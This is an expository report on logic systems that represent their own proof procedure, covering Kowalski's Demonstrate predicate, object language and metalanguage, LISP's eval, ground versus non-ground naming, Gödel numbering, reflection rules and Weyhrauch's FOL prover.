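# Reasoning systems that represent their own proof procedure

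## Background: proofs as search, and a logic that talks about a logic

A formal logic is usually used to state facts about things such as numbers, family trees, or the contents of a database, but it can also describe proofs. If ordinary sentences of a logic state when a conclusion follows from assumptions under the rules of some system, a machine that reasons from those sentences can work out what that system would prove. The system may be a different logic or the same one used to describe it. The computer scientist Robert Kowalski turned this idea into a practical technique. In *Logic for Problem Solving*, Kowalski (1979) wrote that a "simple unsophisticated problem-solver can improve itself by using simulation". From a description of a more sophisticated problem solver, the simple one derives what the other would do, and so comes to behave in the same way.

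### Formal systems

A formal system has a symbolic language, some sentences of that language that serve as starting points (the axioms), and rules of inference for deriving new sentences from those already obtained. A derivation, or proof, is a finite sequence of sentences in which each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A theorem is a sentence that has a derivation. To find out what follows from extra assumptions, we often add them to the axioms. Kowalski's first example has two assumptions: Bob likes logic, and Bob likes anyone who likes logic. Together they imply that Bob likes himself, since he likes logic himself. They do not imply that Bob likes only people who like logic. The implication holds whether or not any of this is true of a real Bob.

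Checking a proof takes no insight. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, one can decide whether any finite sequence of formulas is a derivation from given axioms and rules. Deciding whether a given sentence has a derivation at all is much harder. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing the two, since systems strong enough for arithmetic usually have a mechanical test for being a proof but none for being a theorem. A machine can always generate proofs one after another and stop when one ends in the wanted sentence, but if there is no such proof, it may run forever.

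A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Logicians insist on consistency because an inconsistent system of the ordinary kind proves every sentence, so its theorems carry no information. Soundness is a stronger condition. Rules of inference are sound if they never lead from true sentences to a false one. A system is sound if its rules are sound and its axioms are true, which makes all its theorems true.

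A system can be consistent without being sound. Kowalski's family tree of the Greek gods, for example, lists Zeus as the father of Ares. Suppose somebody adds, falsely, that Zeus is also the mother of Ares. The rules that fathers are male and mothers are female then imply that Zeus is both. The database remains consistent unless it also contains a clause that nobody is both male and female.

This report uses "complete" in two senses. Rules of inference are complete if every conclusion that logically follows from some assumptions can be derived from them. A formal system is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. A system can have sound and complete rules and still leave many sentences undecided.

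### Horn clauses and top-down solving

Most of Kowalski's book uses a very plain kind of sentence, the Horn clause, which has the form "A if B1 and ... and Bn". It has one conclusion and any number of conditions, possibly none, in which case it simply asserts A. The logician Alfred Horn, as Kowalski recalls in a history of the field, studied some of the mathematical properties of these clauses. Here is part of the family tree in this form:

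```
Father(Zeus, Ares)
Mother(Hera, Ares)
Father(Ares, Harmonia)
Mother(Aphrodite, Harmonia)

Parent(x, y) if Father(x, y)
Parent(x, y) if Mother(x, y)
Grandparent(x, y) if Parent(x, z) and Parent(z, y)
```

The letters x, y and z are variables and stand for anyone. Suppose the problem is to find a grandparent of Harmonia, that is, some u for which Grandparent(u, Harmonia) holds. Top-down solving starts from this goal and works backwards:

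1. The goal matches the conclusion of the last rule if x is u and y is Harmonia. The rule's two conditions replace the goal, which leaves Parent(u, z) and Parent(z, Harmonia).
2. The solver selects the second of these. It matches the conclusion of the rule about fathers, and Father(z, Harmonia) takes its place.
3. That goal matches the assertion Father(Ares, Harmonia), so z is Ares. An assertion has no conditions, so nothing replaces the goal and it disappears.
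4. What remains is Parent(u, Ares). The rule about fathers turns it into Father(u, Ares), and the first assertion solves it with u equal to Zeus.

No goals are left, and the values collected along the way contain the answer. If the solver instead uses the rule about mothers at the last step, it finds Hera.

Matching fixes variables only as far as it has to. In the first step, the solver left u open for later steps to fix instead of guessing that it was Ares. Formally, the procedure is a proof by contradiction. The solver adds the denial that Harmonia has any grandparent, then derives a new denial from the last at each step until it reaches the empty clause, which is always false. Kowalski reads each denial as a list of goals still to be solved, which turns a theorem prover into a problem solver. Bottom-up reasoning works in the opposite direction, starting from the assertions and deriving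 new ones (Zeus is a parent of Ares, and so on) until the answer is among them.

### From rules to a proof procedure

The rules of inference determine which steps a solver may take, but not the order in which it takes them. Kowalski calls the collection of all permitted steps from a problem its search space. A proof procedure combines the rules with a systematic strategy for exploring that space. Two proof procedures can therefore have the same rules, and hence the same theorems, but differ greatly in what they find and how soon.

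The grandparent problem shows one source of the difference. Kowalski's full database has eight parent-child pairs. A solver that takes the conditions in their written order starts with Parent(u, z), which all eight pairs satisfy, and must then check whether each child is a parent of Harmonia. Six of the eight checks fail. A solver that starts with Parent(z, Harmonia) has only Ares and Aphrodite to consider, and only Aphrodite fails, because the database does not give her parents. Both orders give the same answers, Zeus and Hera. In a large database, the order can determine whether the solver finds an answer in a reasonable time.

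The order in which a solver tries the clauses can do worse damage. Let 0 be a number, and let s(x), the successor of x, be a number if x is:

```
Numb(0)
Numb(s(x)) if Numb(x)
```

The problem is to find any number. A breadth-first solver, which explores all branches to one depth before going deeper, finds 0 at once. A depth-first solver follows one branch to its end before trying another. If it always uses the second clause first, it reduces the problem to finding a smaller number, then a still smaller one, without end. The clauses and rules allow a proof, but this procedure never reaches it. A proof procedure is complete only if the search space contains a proof whenever the conclusion follows and the strategy eventually explores every part of the space.

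Prolog, the programming language based on Horn clauses that Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel developed in Marseilles in 1972, searches depth-first and takes conditions in the order they are written. In *The Early Years of Logic Programming*, Kowalski (1988) recalls finding this hard to accept and coming round only in about 1976 to Prolog's balance between a primitive theorem prover and a very high-level programming language. In Kowalski's formula, an algorithm equals logic plus control. Prolog's clauses supply the logic, but its control, the order of search, is fixed, so a programmer who wants different behaviour has to write different clauses. Those clauses can describe another proof procedure with better control.

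### Using a sentence and mentioning it

Describing a proof procedure requires talking about sentences, so one has to distinguish using an expression from mentioning it. "Socrates is human" uses a name to say something about a man, while "'Socrates' has eight letters" mentions the name to say something about the name itself. The philosopher Donald Davidson (1979) connects this distinction to quotation marks, since an expression that would normally be used is only mentioned inside them. He suggests that one reason people confuse use with mention is that the marks are easy to overlook or leave out.

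The same is true of whole sentences. "Socrates is mortal" is a claim about Socrates. "'Socrates is mortal' follows from 'Socrates is human' and 'all humans are mortal'" is a claim about three sentences, and it would still be true if Socrates were immortal. Every claim that something is provable is likewise a claim about sentences.

Horn clause logic has no quotation marks, but its terms can name sentences, just as the term s(s(0)), a string of symbols, names the number two. Once sentences have names, a predicate can relate them to one another as Father relates Zeus to Ares. Kowalski's provability predicate, Demonstrate, relates the name of some assumptions to the name of a conclusion.

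### Object language and metalanguage

Logicians call the language being discussed the object language and the language used to discuss it the metalanguage. *The Semantic Theory of Truth*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of using English, the metalanguage, to discuss German, the object language, whose sentences are about the world. The distinction became standard through the logician Alfred Tarski, who wanted to define truth without running into the liar paradox. The paradox comes from the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Tarski allowed the word "true", as applied to the sentences of one language, only in a separate metalanguage, so that no sentence could call itself true or false.

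Kowalski also begins with two languages. The metalanguage contains a definition of provability in the object language, but it need not be the richer of the two. Horn clauses can define the proof procedure of any object language, because any proof procedure that a computer can carry out can be written as a Horn clause program. A Horn clause solver can thus reason about proofs in full standard logic, even though it could not handle the sentences of that logic directly. Kowalski then observes that each language could contain a definition of the other's proof procedure, and that the two languages need not differ. If they are the same, a single language contains a correct definition of its own proof procedure and serves as both object language and metalanguage.

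This looks like the mixture of object language and metalanguage that Tarski set out to prevent. Natural languages mix the two all the time, and Kowalski wanted the same freedom for practical ends such as understanding English, managing databases and editing programs. The mixture is possible because the predicate expresses provability rather than truth. The counterpart of the liar is then "This sentence is unprovable". In a consistent system with a correct definition of its own provability, that sentence is true but the system cannot prove it, and no contradiction follows.

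### LISP and its *eval*

Programmers already had an example of a language defined in itself. LISP, which John McCarthy designed in the late 1950s for work on artificial intelligence, writes both data and programs as lists. The formula x + 3y + z becomes (PLUS X (TIMES 3 Y) Z). *History of Lisp* (McCarthy, 1979) recounts that McCarthy wrote a universal function in LISP, called *eval*, to show that the language described computation more neatly than Turing machines. *Eval* takes an expression and a list of values for its variables and computes the expression's value. If X is 1, Y is 2 and Z is 4, it computes 11 for the list above. Writing *eval* required a notation for LISP functions as LISP data, which McCarthy devised for a paper without expecting anyone to program in it. Steve Russell then noticed that *eval* could serve as an interpreter and translated it into machine code by hand, which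 made LISP a working programming language. The paper, *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I* (1960), had already described the closely related function *apply* as a universal Turing machine in theory and an interpreter in practice.

Kowalski reports that studying what would correspond to *eval* in logic led him and Kenneth Bowen to propose merging object language and metalanguage. Demonstrate closely parallels *eval*. It takes a conclusion and the assumptions from which it should follow, much as *eval* takes an expression and an environment that gives values to its symbols. A machine can solve either kind of problem by working through the definition of *eval* or Demonstrate, or by calling its own evaluator or proof procedure directly.

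The parallel with LISP fails in one respect, which gives logic an advantage. A LISP function has fixed inputs, so a direct call to the evaluator can always replace the definition of *eval*. A relation in logic has no fixed inputs, so one can leave the assumptions partly unknown and ask which additions would make a given conclusion follow. A direct call cannot answer such a question, so the definition is needed.

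Robert Boyer and J Moore had come across something similar in Edinburgh in 1972. They built a logic programming language called Baroque and used it to write an interpreter for a LISP-like language. According to Kowalski, programs in the LISP-like language ran about ten times slower than similar programs directly in Baroque. But because the interpreter consisted of logical clauses, it could run on unspecified inputs, and it proved simple theorems about programs, such as that a list of length 3 exists.

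Kowalski's approach depends on the definition of provability. Someone has to write it in clauses as plain as those of the family tree, and it has to match the procedure it describes, or the simulation will produce answers that the procedure would never give. Even a correct definition has to be useful enough to justify the extra computation, since running a proof procedure is generally faster than deriving what it would do. A system that contains a definition of its own proofs can also be asked about itself, such as whether it is consistent or whether the things it proves are true, but theorems of Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb limit what it can answer.

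## Writing a proof procedure as a predicate

For Demonstrate to relate assumptions to conclusions, the language must have terms for everything a proof procedure handles: predicate symbols, variables, atoms (single statements without "if" or "and", such as Human(Socrates)), rules, lists of goals and whole programs.

### Names for sentences

Kowalski illustrates the names with a small program:

```
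F1  Fallible(x) if Human(x)
F2  Human(Turing)
F3  Human(Socrates)
F4  Greek(Socrates)
```

The problem is to find somebody who is both fallible and Greek. A term of the form atom(P, t) names an atom, where P names its predicate symbol and t its list of arguments. A dot joins the members of a list, and NIL ends it. The constant X names the variable x, so atom(Fallible, X.NIL) is the name of Fallible(x), and the two goals together have this name:

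```
atom(Fallible, X.NIL).atom(Greek, X.NIL).NIL
```

For the program, Kowalski uses bare constants, F for the whole and F1 to F4 for its rules. A constant carries no information about the sentence it names, so further clauses have to supply the contents. For the first and last rules they are:

```
Member(F1, F)
Parts(F1, atom(Fallible, X.NIL), atom(Human, X.NIL).NIL)

Member(F4, F)
Parts(F4, atom(Greek, Socrates.NIL), NIL)
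```

F2 and F3 have clauses of the same form, which come between these.

Parts relates a rule to its head (the conclusion) and its body (the list of conditions). An assertion such as F4 has an empty body. The example mixes two ways of naming that *In Praise of Impredicativity* (Bry, 2018) distinguishes in a survey of the field. The terms built with atom preserve the structure of what they name, while F1 works like a quotation treated as a single symbol.

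X is a constant that names a variable. In F1 the letter x stands for anyone, whereas X stands for one particular letter in a program. A solver working with the clauses above therefore cannot replace X by Socrates, just as it cannot replace Turing by Socrates. Logicians call a term without variables ground, so names like X are ground names. Their disadvantage is that the metalanguage has to describe everything that the object-level procedure does with x.

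For a full definition, Kowalski suggests numbering the variables as var(1), var(2) and so on, writing the rule with head s and body t as proc(s, t), and representing a program as a list of these proc terms. The name of F1 is then proc(atom(Fallible, var(1).NIL), atom(Human, var(1).NIL).NIL), which makes the separate Parts clause unnecessary. A substitution is also a list, with a term sub(s, t) for each variable s and the term t that replaces it.

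### The two clauses

Kowalski calls a rule of the object program a procedure. With that in mind, the top level of the definition is short:

```
D1  Demonstrate(prog, goals) if Empty(goals)

D2  Demonstrate(prog, goals) if
        Select(goals, goal, rest) and
        Member(procedure, prog) and
        Renamevars(procedure, goals, procedure') and
        Parts(procedure', head, body) and
        Match(goal, head, sub) and
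        Add(body, rest, intergoals) and
        Apply(intergoals, sub, newgoals) and
        Demonstrate(prog, newgoals)
```

Under D1, any program solves an empty list of goals. D2 describes one step of top-down solving and then the remaining steps. Select picks a goal and sets the others aside. Member finds a rule in the program, Renamevars gives that rule fresh variables, and Parts splits the renamed rule into head and body. Match looks for a substitution that makes the selected goal and the head identical. Add combines the body with the goals set aside, and Apply makes the substitution throughout the new list. The last condition requires the program to solve the resulting list.

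Renaming keeps a rule's variables distinct from unrelated variables in the goals. For example, the goals Fallible(Turing) and Greek(x) ask whether Turing is fallible and whether anybody is Greek. Without renaming, matching the first goal with the head of F1, which also uses x, would set x to Turing. Apply would then turn the second goal into Greek(Turing), which has no solution. With numbered variables, if the largest variable number in the goals is 3, adding 3 to every variable number in the rule prevents the clash.

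Match can be defined by saying that sub matches two expressions if applying it to either gives the same result. This definition is correct, but Kowalski warns that a solver using it may loop when the expressions do not match, presumably because it keeps trying new substitutions. A safer definition works through the two expressions part by part, carrying along the substitution built so far and stopping at the first conflict.

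### The fallible Greek, step by step

Kowalski leaves running this example as an exercise. Here "Human X" is short for atom(Human, X.NIL), and Select always takes the first goal.

1. The problem is Demonstrate(F, goals), where the goals are Fallible X and Greek X. The list is not empty, so D1 does not apply. D2 selects Fallible X and sets Greek X aside. Member offers F1. Renamed, it has the head Fallible Y and the body Human Y. Match replaces Y by X. Add gives the list Human Y, Greek X, and Apply turns it into Human X, Greek X.
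2. The problem is now to demonstrate Human X and Greek X. D2 selects Human X. F1 does not match, because its head is about being fallible. F2 matches if Turing replaces X. Its body is empty, so only Greek X remains, and Apply turns it into Greek Turing.
3. Nothing matches Greek Turing. F1, F2 and F3 have the wrong predicate symbol. F4 has the right one, but Socrates and Turing are different constants. This branch fails.
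4. The solver returns to the second step and asks Member for another rule. F3 matches Human X if Socrates replaces X, which leaves Greek Socrates.
5. F4 matches Greek Socrates without any replacement. Its body is empty and no other goals remain, so the new list is NIL.
6. D1 solves Demonstrate(F, NIL), and the original problem is solved.

Neither D1 nor D2 includes a step for going back to try another rule. The solver that runs the two clauses backtracks through the several solutions of Member, so the simulated procedure backtracks too. The solver also sets the simulated order of search, trying F2 before F3 only because it meets their Member clauses in that order. A definition can instead control its own search. In another exercise, Kowalski represents a branch of the search as a list of nodes, each with its goals, its selected goal and the rules not yet tried on that goal. When the tip has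 no untried rules left, the definition deletes it and continues from the previous node.

### What it takes for the definition to be correct

Let Pr be the complete definition, with D1, D2 and all the lower-level clauses. Kowalski's test for Pr is correct representability. For any object-language sentences X and Y, with names X' and Y', the following two statements must stand or fall together:

- Y has a derivation from X in the object language.
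- Demonstrate(X', Y') has a derivation from Pr in the metalanguage.

If the first holds without the second, the definition has missed a proof. If the second holds without the first, it has invented one.

Kowalski compares this with the definition of addition. As before, s(x) is the successor of x:

```
Plus(0, x, x)
Plus(s(x), y, s(z)) if Plus(x, y, z)
```

To derive 1 + 1 = 2, written Plus(s(0), s(0), s(s(0))), a solver uses the second clause to reduce it to Plus(0, s(0), s(0)), which is a case of the first clause. If the third argument is 3 instead, the reduction leads to Plus(0, s(0), s(s(0))), which matches neither clause. The two clauses imply all the true sums and no false ones, so they represent addition correctly.

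The two clauses for Plus do not, however, imply that 1 + 1 is not 3, because both would still be true if Plus held of every three numbers. The same argument applies to any collection of Horn clauses that each have a conclusion, and so to Pr. D1 and D2 would also be true if Demonstrate held between every program and every list of goals. Correct representability is therefore one-sided. Pr implies "Demonstrate(X', Y')" when a proof exists, but it need not imply "not Demonstrate(X', Y')" when none does.

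For addition, we can supply the missing half by reading each definition as "if and only if", so that Plus holds only in the cases the clauses give. A search that ends in failure, like the one for 1 + 1 = 3, then amounts to a proof of the negation. With Demonstrate, this works only if the simulated search ends. If a program's only rule is "Numb(x) if Numb(s(x))" and the goal is Numb(0), the search leads to Numb(s(0)), then to Numb(s(s(0))), and so on forever. No proof exists, but the simulation, like the real search, never ends.

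A cleverer definition might detect this particular loop, but no definition can detect every loop. If Pr settled every negative case correctly, a machine could search in parallel for derivations of Demonstrate(X', Y') and of its negation, and one of the searches would always end. This would be a mechanical test for theorems, and no such test exists for arithmetic or Horn clause logic.

The condition also covers only whether a derivation exists, not whether a given solver will find it. Even if there is nothing logically wrong with the obvious definition of Match, a depth-first solver using it could get stuck in the second step above, where F1 fails to match Human X, and never reach Socrates.

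### Control and output

The run above establishes that the program solves the two goals without telling us who is fallible and Greek. The replacement of X by Socrates appears only as a value of sub inside D2, and the two arguments of Demonstrate have no room for it. One can add a third argument that collects the substitutions. Kowalski goes further and argues that a real proof procedure determines a relation between four things:

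```
Demonstrate(x, y, u, z)
```

Here x names the assumptions and y the conclusion, as before, while u specifies the control and z is the procedure's output. The control may specify a method of proof, or whether to look for one solution, all solutions or the best. It also determines the kind of output, which may be a proof, a substitution, a yes or no, or a trace of everything the procedure generated as it searched. A trace can be useful even when the search found nothing.

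Kowalski's example is a database S of suppliers and parts, with the question of how many suppliers of stationery there are in London:

```
Demonstrate(S, goals, all(X), z) and Count(z, w)
```

Here "goals" is short for the list that names the two conditions Supplies(x, Stationery) and Location(x, London). The control all(X) specifies a list of all distinct answers for X, and Count finds the length w of that list. An ordinary goal about suppliers could not easily collect these answers, because the solver finds each one on a different branch of the search and discards one branch when it starts the next. all(X) can refer to the variable x because X is a ground name for it.

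The idea soon appeared in a working language, metaProlog, with the last two arguments merged. *A Meta-Level Extension of Prolog* (Bowen and Weinberg, 1985) describes the language's predicate demo, which relates a theory, a goal and a term for search information. If that term is proof(P), the system builds up the proof in P. If it is branch(B), the call always succeeds, even when the goal has no solution, and returns the left-most branch of the search. Backtracking then yields the other branches in turn. Bowen and Weinberg see logic programming as concerned with how one discovers proofs as well as whether they exist, so they think a program should be able to handle strategies and search spaces like any other data.

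### Variables that stand for themselves

Most Prolog programmers write something much shorter than D1 and D2. Every self-respecting Prolog textbook includes the "vanilla" interpreter, according to Demers and Malenfant (1995), in *Reflection in logic, functional and object-oriented programming*. It has three clauses:

```
Solve(Empty)
Solve(x & y) if Solve(x) and Solve(y)
Solve(x) if Clause(x, y) and Solve(y)
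```

The object program appears as a list of facts:

```
Clause(Fallible(x), Human(x))
Clause(Human(Turing), Empty)
Clause(Human(Socrates), Empty)
Clause(Greek(Socrates), Empty)
```

Here the object variable x is a variable of the metalanguage. Given the goal Solve(Fallible(x) & Greek(x)), Prolog renames the variables, does the matching and keeps track of the substitution. It tries Turing, fails, tries Socrates and prints x = Socrates. This removes the machinery behind Renamevars, Match and Apply, along with most of the computation needed to run it.

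In the third clause for Solve, x stands for a sentence, while in the first Clause fact it stands for a person. Untyped classical logic has a single domain for all variables, so it cannot restrict one x to sentences and another to people. Patricia Hill and John Lloyd concluded that in an untyped logic the intended meaning of the vanilla interpreter could never be a model of its clauses.

*Why Untyped Nonground Metaprogramming Is Not (Much Of) a Problem* (Martens and De Schreye, 1995) illustrates the problem with an object program of two facts: p(x), which holds for everything, and q(a). The only variable-free atoms built from the program's own symbols that follow from it are p(a) and q(a). The vanilla version also has the consequences Solve(p(Empty)) and Solve(p(q(a))). If p means "is mortal" and q(a) means that Socrates is Greek, then Solve(p(q(a))) means that the sentence "Socrates is Greek"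 is mortal.

They defend the vanilla interpreter by arguing that the nonsense arises only for certain object programs. They call a program language independent if adding new symbols to the language leaves its consequences unchanged. The program with p(x) is not language independent, because adding a constant b adds the consequence p(b). Martens and De Schreye prove that, for language-independent programs, p(t) is a consequence of the object program exactly when Solve(p(t)) is a consequence of the vanilla program. The result extends to programs with negation, as long as no predicate depends on its own negation. No mechanical test can recognise every language-independent program, but a program is language independent if every variable in each rule occurs in at least one of that rule's unnegated conditions. The program about the fallible Greek meets this condition.

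Addition does not, because the clause Plus(0, x, x) has variables and no conditions. A vanilla interpreter for Plus therefore implies that 0 plus Empty is Empty. Such clauses are very common in logic programming, and for them Martens and De Schreye use another kind of model that more closely follows what a logic program computes. They also point out that untyped programs have Hill and Lloyd's problem whenever a function symbol makes sense for only some arguments. That is fair, but it shows only that the vanilla interpreter is no worse than other untyped programs, not that it is correct.

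A second difficulty appears when a metaprogram has to examine variables or change a program. Prolog's command assert adds a clause to the program while it is running. Bowen and Weinberg consider two rules for h in a program that so far has no clauses for p:

```
h if x = a and assert(p(x)) and p(b)
h if assert(p(x)) and x = a and p(b)
```

The two rules have the same conditions in a different order, which should make no difference in logic. But in the first rule x already has the value a, so Prolog adds p(a), and p(b) fails. In the second, x has no value yet, so Prolog adds p(x) as true for everything, and p(b) succeeds. In metaProlog the programmer has to state which is meant by writing out the quantifier, and the x inside it is then a constant. Bry gives an even simpler case, a predicate that is true of a clause if some variable occurs in it only once. This predicate makes no sense for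 a clause in which constants have replaced the variables.

### The Gödel language

Hill and Lloyd acted on this conclusion by designing a new programming language, Gödel. It is strongly typed and based on a logic with several sorts of individuals, so a variable for people cannot take a sentence as its value. It represents object programs by ground names. Hill's *The Gödel Programming Language* lists the programs it should help people write, which are those that analyse, transform, compile, verify or debug other programs. These tasks require inspecting variables themselves as well as their values. Most of Gödel's deduction system is available within the language, including a predicate for provability. Unlike Kowalski's amalgamated language, Gödel keeps the object language and metalanguage separate.

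The objection to ground names was that they were slow. Demers and Malenfant explain that the definition of Demonstrate then has to simulate the whole process of substitution, which takes a great deal of time and memory. They mention partial evaluation as one remedy, which specialises the interpreter to a particular object program in advance, but in 1995 Gödel still lagged behind Prolog. *Effective meta-programming in declarative languages*, a study of Gödel, argues that the non-ground representation is too inexpressive for most metaprogramming, while the ground one is expressive enough but laborious to use and far too slow to interpret.

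The choice divided logic programmers. Paul Tarau complained that type and mode declarations in Mercury, another strict logic language, were enough to "break meta-programming once and for all", and recalled that Turbo Prolog had left users with an interpreter a hundred times slower. Henderson and Somogyi (1996), in *Ground Representation*, replied that the non-ground representation was a bad idea anyway, and cited the Mercury compiler, a large metaprogram, as evidence that it was unnecessary. The compiler is good evidence that ground names suffice for serious work, but weaker evidence about interpreters like Demonstrate, which have to match and substitute at every step.

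### Sentences without names

For Bry, the dispute shows a fault in the logic rather than in the programmers. Ground names force people to write matching again in the metalanguage, although the metalanguage already has it, and systems that confuse the two kinds of variable work well in practice. Bry therefore proposes a logic in which the practice is legitimate. Reflective Predicate Logic drops the distinction between terms and formulas, so that a sentence can be an argument of a predicate directly:

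```
believes(ann, (for all x, believes(bill, x)))
```

This means that Ann believes that Bill believes everything, and it contains no name for the inner sentence. The second change is that a symbol is a variable only if a quantifier makes it one. There are no variables in likes(ann, bill), but in "there is an ann such that likes(ann, bill)", ann is a variable, and the sentence means that somebody likes Bill. Every expression is therefore complete as it stands, and the ambiguity behind the two rules for h cannot arise, but programmers have to write out the quantifiers that Prolog leaves implicit.

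Bry's semantics assigns truth values to whole expressions, including those with quantifiers inside them, and treats two expressions as the same if they differ only in the names of their bound variables. Ambivalent Logic, an earlier system along these lines, did not guarantee that equivalence, so Ann could believe "for all x, believes(bill, x)" without believing the same sentence with y in place of x. The new logic agrees with the old one on ordinary first-order sentences.

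Logicians separated terms from formulas to avoid paradoxes such as Russell's. In Reflective Predicate Logic, which does not separate them, one can define a predicate e that holds of exactly those predicates that do not hold of themselves. Then e holds of itself if and only if it does not, which is Russell's paradox. Bry replies that the definition of e is simply an inconsistent sentence, like "p and not p", and that nobody rejects a language because it can express a contradiction. The paradox is serious only if every expression has to define a set, and Bry gives up that assumption. The reply works for the logic itself, which does not require such an e to exist, but programmers still have to make sure that their own programs are consistent.

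### Provability as a property of numbers

Kurt Gödel had defined a provability predicate in 1931 using only the vocabulary of arithmetic. As Bry describes the coding, each symbol has a number, and a formula whose symbols have the numbers s1, s2, s3 and so on has the code 2^s1 × 3^s2 × 5^s3 and so on through the primes. If "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, the code of "0 = 0" is 2^1 × 3^2 × 5^1, or 90. Since each whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, the code determines the formula. Kowalski's atom(Human, X.NIL) shows a formula's structure directly, whereas 90 has to be factorised first.

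Since a proof is a sequence of formulas, one can code it in the same way, with the codes of the formulas as exponents. The numbers grow at once. If "0 = 0" is an axiom, its one-line proof has the code 2^90, which has 28 digits. Let Proof(p, f) mean that p codes a proof whose last formula has the code f. One can express this with addition, multiplication and the usual logical vocabulary. Gödel's predicate Bew, from the German word for proof, is then

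```
Bew(f):  there is a number p such that Proof(p, f)
```

This form shows why provability is one-sided. For any two particular numbers p and f, a modest system of arithmetic proves either Proof(p, f) or its negation, because the check always ends. If a formula has a proof, the system can verify the number that codes the proof and conclude that such a number exists. If the formula has no proof, the system can rule out 0, 1, 2 and so on individually, but these infinitely many refutations do not form a finite proof that every candidate fails.

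The other half of correct representability is harder to guarantee here than with Horn clauses. With Horn clauses, Pr implies only what its clauses build up step by step, so if they describe the procedure accurately, it cannot imply that a proof exists when there is none. A richer system might prove "there is a number p such that Proof(p, f)" although no number codes such a proof. Ruling this out requires assuming that the system is 1-consistent, meaning that whenever it proves that a number with some checkable property exists, such a number does exist.

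According to Bry, Bew inspired the Demonstrate of Bowen and Kowalski, but the two predicates serve different purposes. Bew suits general theorems about what a system can prove, because these need only a few properties of the predicate, called the derivability conditions. It would be far too slow as a program, since it would have to test one number after another until it found one that coded a proof. It has no counterpart to Select, Match and Apply, which let the solver get from Fallible X to Socrates in a few steps.

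## Moving between proving and proving provable

When a solver finishes running through D1 and D2, it has derived Demonstrate(F, goals), a sentence about a program and a list of goals. It has not yet derived that anybody is fallible or Greek, because Fallible and Greek occur in that sentence only inside names. The solver needs a further rule of inference to derive a sentence about people from the sentence about names, and another to go in the opposite direction.

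### The two reflection rules

The downward reflection rule passes from "P is provable", once the system has proved it, to P. The upward rule passes from P, once proved, to "P is provable". Bowen and Kowalski gave both rules in their 1982 paper on amalgamating object language and metalanguage, in a form that covers conclusions drawn from assumptions. Van Harmelen (1989), in *On the Efficiency of Meta-level Inference*, restates them with L for the object language and M for the metalanguage:

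```
Downward:  from   Pr ⊢M Demonstrate(A', B')
           infer  A ⊢L B

Upward:    from   A ⊢L B
           infer  Pr ⊢M Demonstrate(A', B')
```

"A ⊢L B" means that B can be derived from A in L, and A' and B' are the names of A and B in M. Every expression of L must have at least one variable-free name in M.

Each rule depends on one half of correct representability. If Demonstrate(A', B') could be derived from Pr when B does not follow from A, the downward rule would wrongly imply that B follows from A. If B followed from A but Demonstrate(A', B') could not be derived from Pr, the upward rule would wrongly imply that it could. When Pr represents provability in L correctly, a system can establish that B follows from A by direct execution, deriving B from A in L, or by simulation, deriving Demonstrate(A', B') from Pr in M. Whenever one derivation exists, so does the other, and the rules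 let the system infer one result from the other.

Bowen and Kowalski were particularly interested in the case where L and M are the same language. A proof procedure that encounters the goal Demonstrate(A', B') can then call itself on A and B instead of using the definition of Demonstrate, and continue with the answer. For the question about London's suppliers of stationery, it could find the suppliers directly and use the metalanguage only to collect and count them.

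### What each direction is good for

Direct execution is usually faster, since simulation turns each step of top-down solving into a series of smaller problems. Van Harmelen writes that Bowen and Kowalski thought the object language was often the more natural and efficient place to solve a problem. They wanted to combine this directness with the greater power of the metalanguage.

Part of that power is generality. Kowalski gives three small problems. Socrates is mortal because he is human and all humans are mortal. A certain mushroom is poisonous because it is a boletus and every boletus is poisonous. Puff is an animal because Puff is a dragon and all dragons are animals. In the object language these are three separate proofs. In the metalanguage, one proof shows that for any variable x, predicate symbols P and Q, and term t,

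```
Q(t)  can be derived from  P(t)  and  "Q(x) if P(x)"
```

The proof uses D1 and D2. The goal Q(t) matches the head of the rule when t replaces x, which leaves the goal P(t). This goal matches the assertion P(t), so no goals remain and D1 applies. None of these steps depends on what P, Q and t are, so the result is general. A system can substitute Human, Mortal and Socrates for them and use the downward rule to conclude that Socrates is mortal, without searching for a proof. Kowalski calls the example trivial, and the saving here is negligible, but it grows with the length of the proof that the general result replaces.

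Simulation can also run with some of its inputs missing. Suppose the first argument of Demonstrate is a list of assumptions that includes "Mortal(x) if Human(x)" and has an unknown remainder. To explain the conclusion Mortal(Socrates), the solver can fill the remainder with Human(Socrates). If several Demonstrate goals share the same unknown, the solver can find one assumption that explains several conclusions. For example, if Socrates and Turing are both known to be human and both are found to be mortal, the missing assumption may be the general rule that humans are mortal.

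Any conclusion follows from itself, so an unrestricted search could answer that Socrates is mortal because he is mortal, or explain several conclusions by their conjunction. Kowalski says that a sufficiently constrained proof procedure will avoid such answers, but does not give the constraints. A search for interesting consequences needs similar guidance. To find any y that follows from X and is interesting, the solver should work on the goals Demonstrate(X', y) and Interesting(y) together, using the test for interest to guide the derivation instead of filtering its results afterwards.

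The two methods work well together for hypothetical questions. Most versions of Prolog, and the earlier languages of the PLANNER family, handle a question like "what would follow if X were true?" by adding X to the program, trying to prove the conclusion, and then removing X. Kowalski considers this extremely dangerous because the assumptions change in the middle of a proof. With Demonstrate, the extended program is an argument of the predicate, and the original program doesn't change. Since both arguments are known, the system can solve the goal by direct execution without losing speed.

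### FOL and its partial models

FOL, a Stanford program for reasoning in first-order logic, was already moving between levels in this way. Weyhrauch describes it in *Prolegomena to a Theory of Formal Reasoning* (1978). Kowalski regards the equivalence of direct execution and simulation as identical to Weyhrauch's reflection principles. Harrison, in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (1995), suggests that FOL was perhaps the first formal reasoning system to use reflection.

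Weyhrauch presents FOL as a partner in conversation. The user declares a vocabulary, states axioms, and builds proofs by giving commands. FOL prints the results as numbered lines, each followed in parentheses by the numbers of the assumptions it depends on. A line is a theorem only if it depends on no assumptions. If line 1 assumes that Socrates is a man and that all men are mortal, then the line "Socrates is mortal" ends with (1) and is not a theorem.

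An FOL theory also contains a representation of the things it is about. In logic, a model of a language specifies the objects its terms refer to and the relations its predicates express. A model of arithmetic determines the answer to every question about whole numbers, which no program can do. Weyhrauch therefore uses simulation structures, which are roughly the computable parts of models. A simulation structure has an algorithm for each predicate, which returns true, false or "don't know", and one for each function, which returns a value or "don't know".

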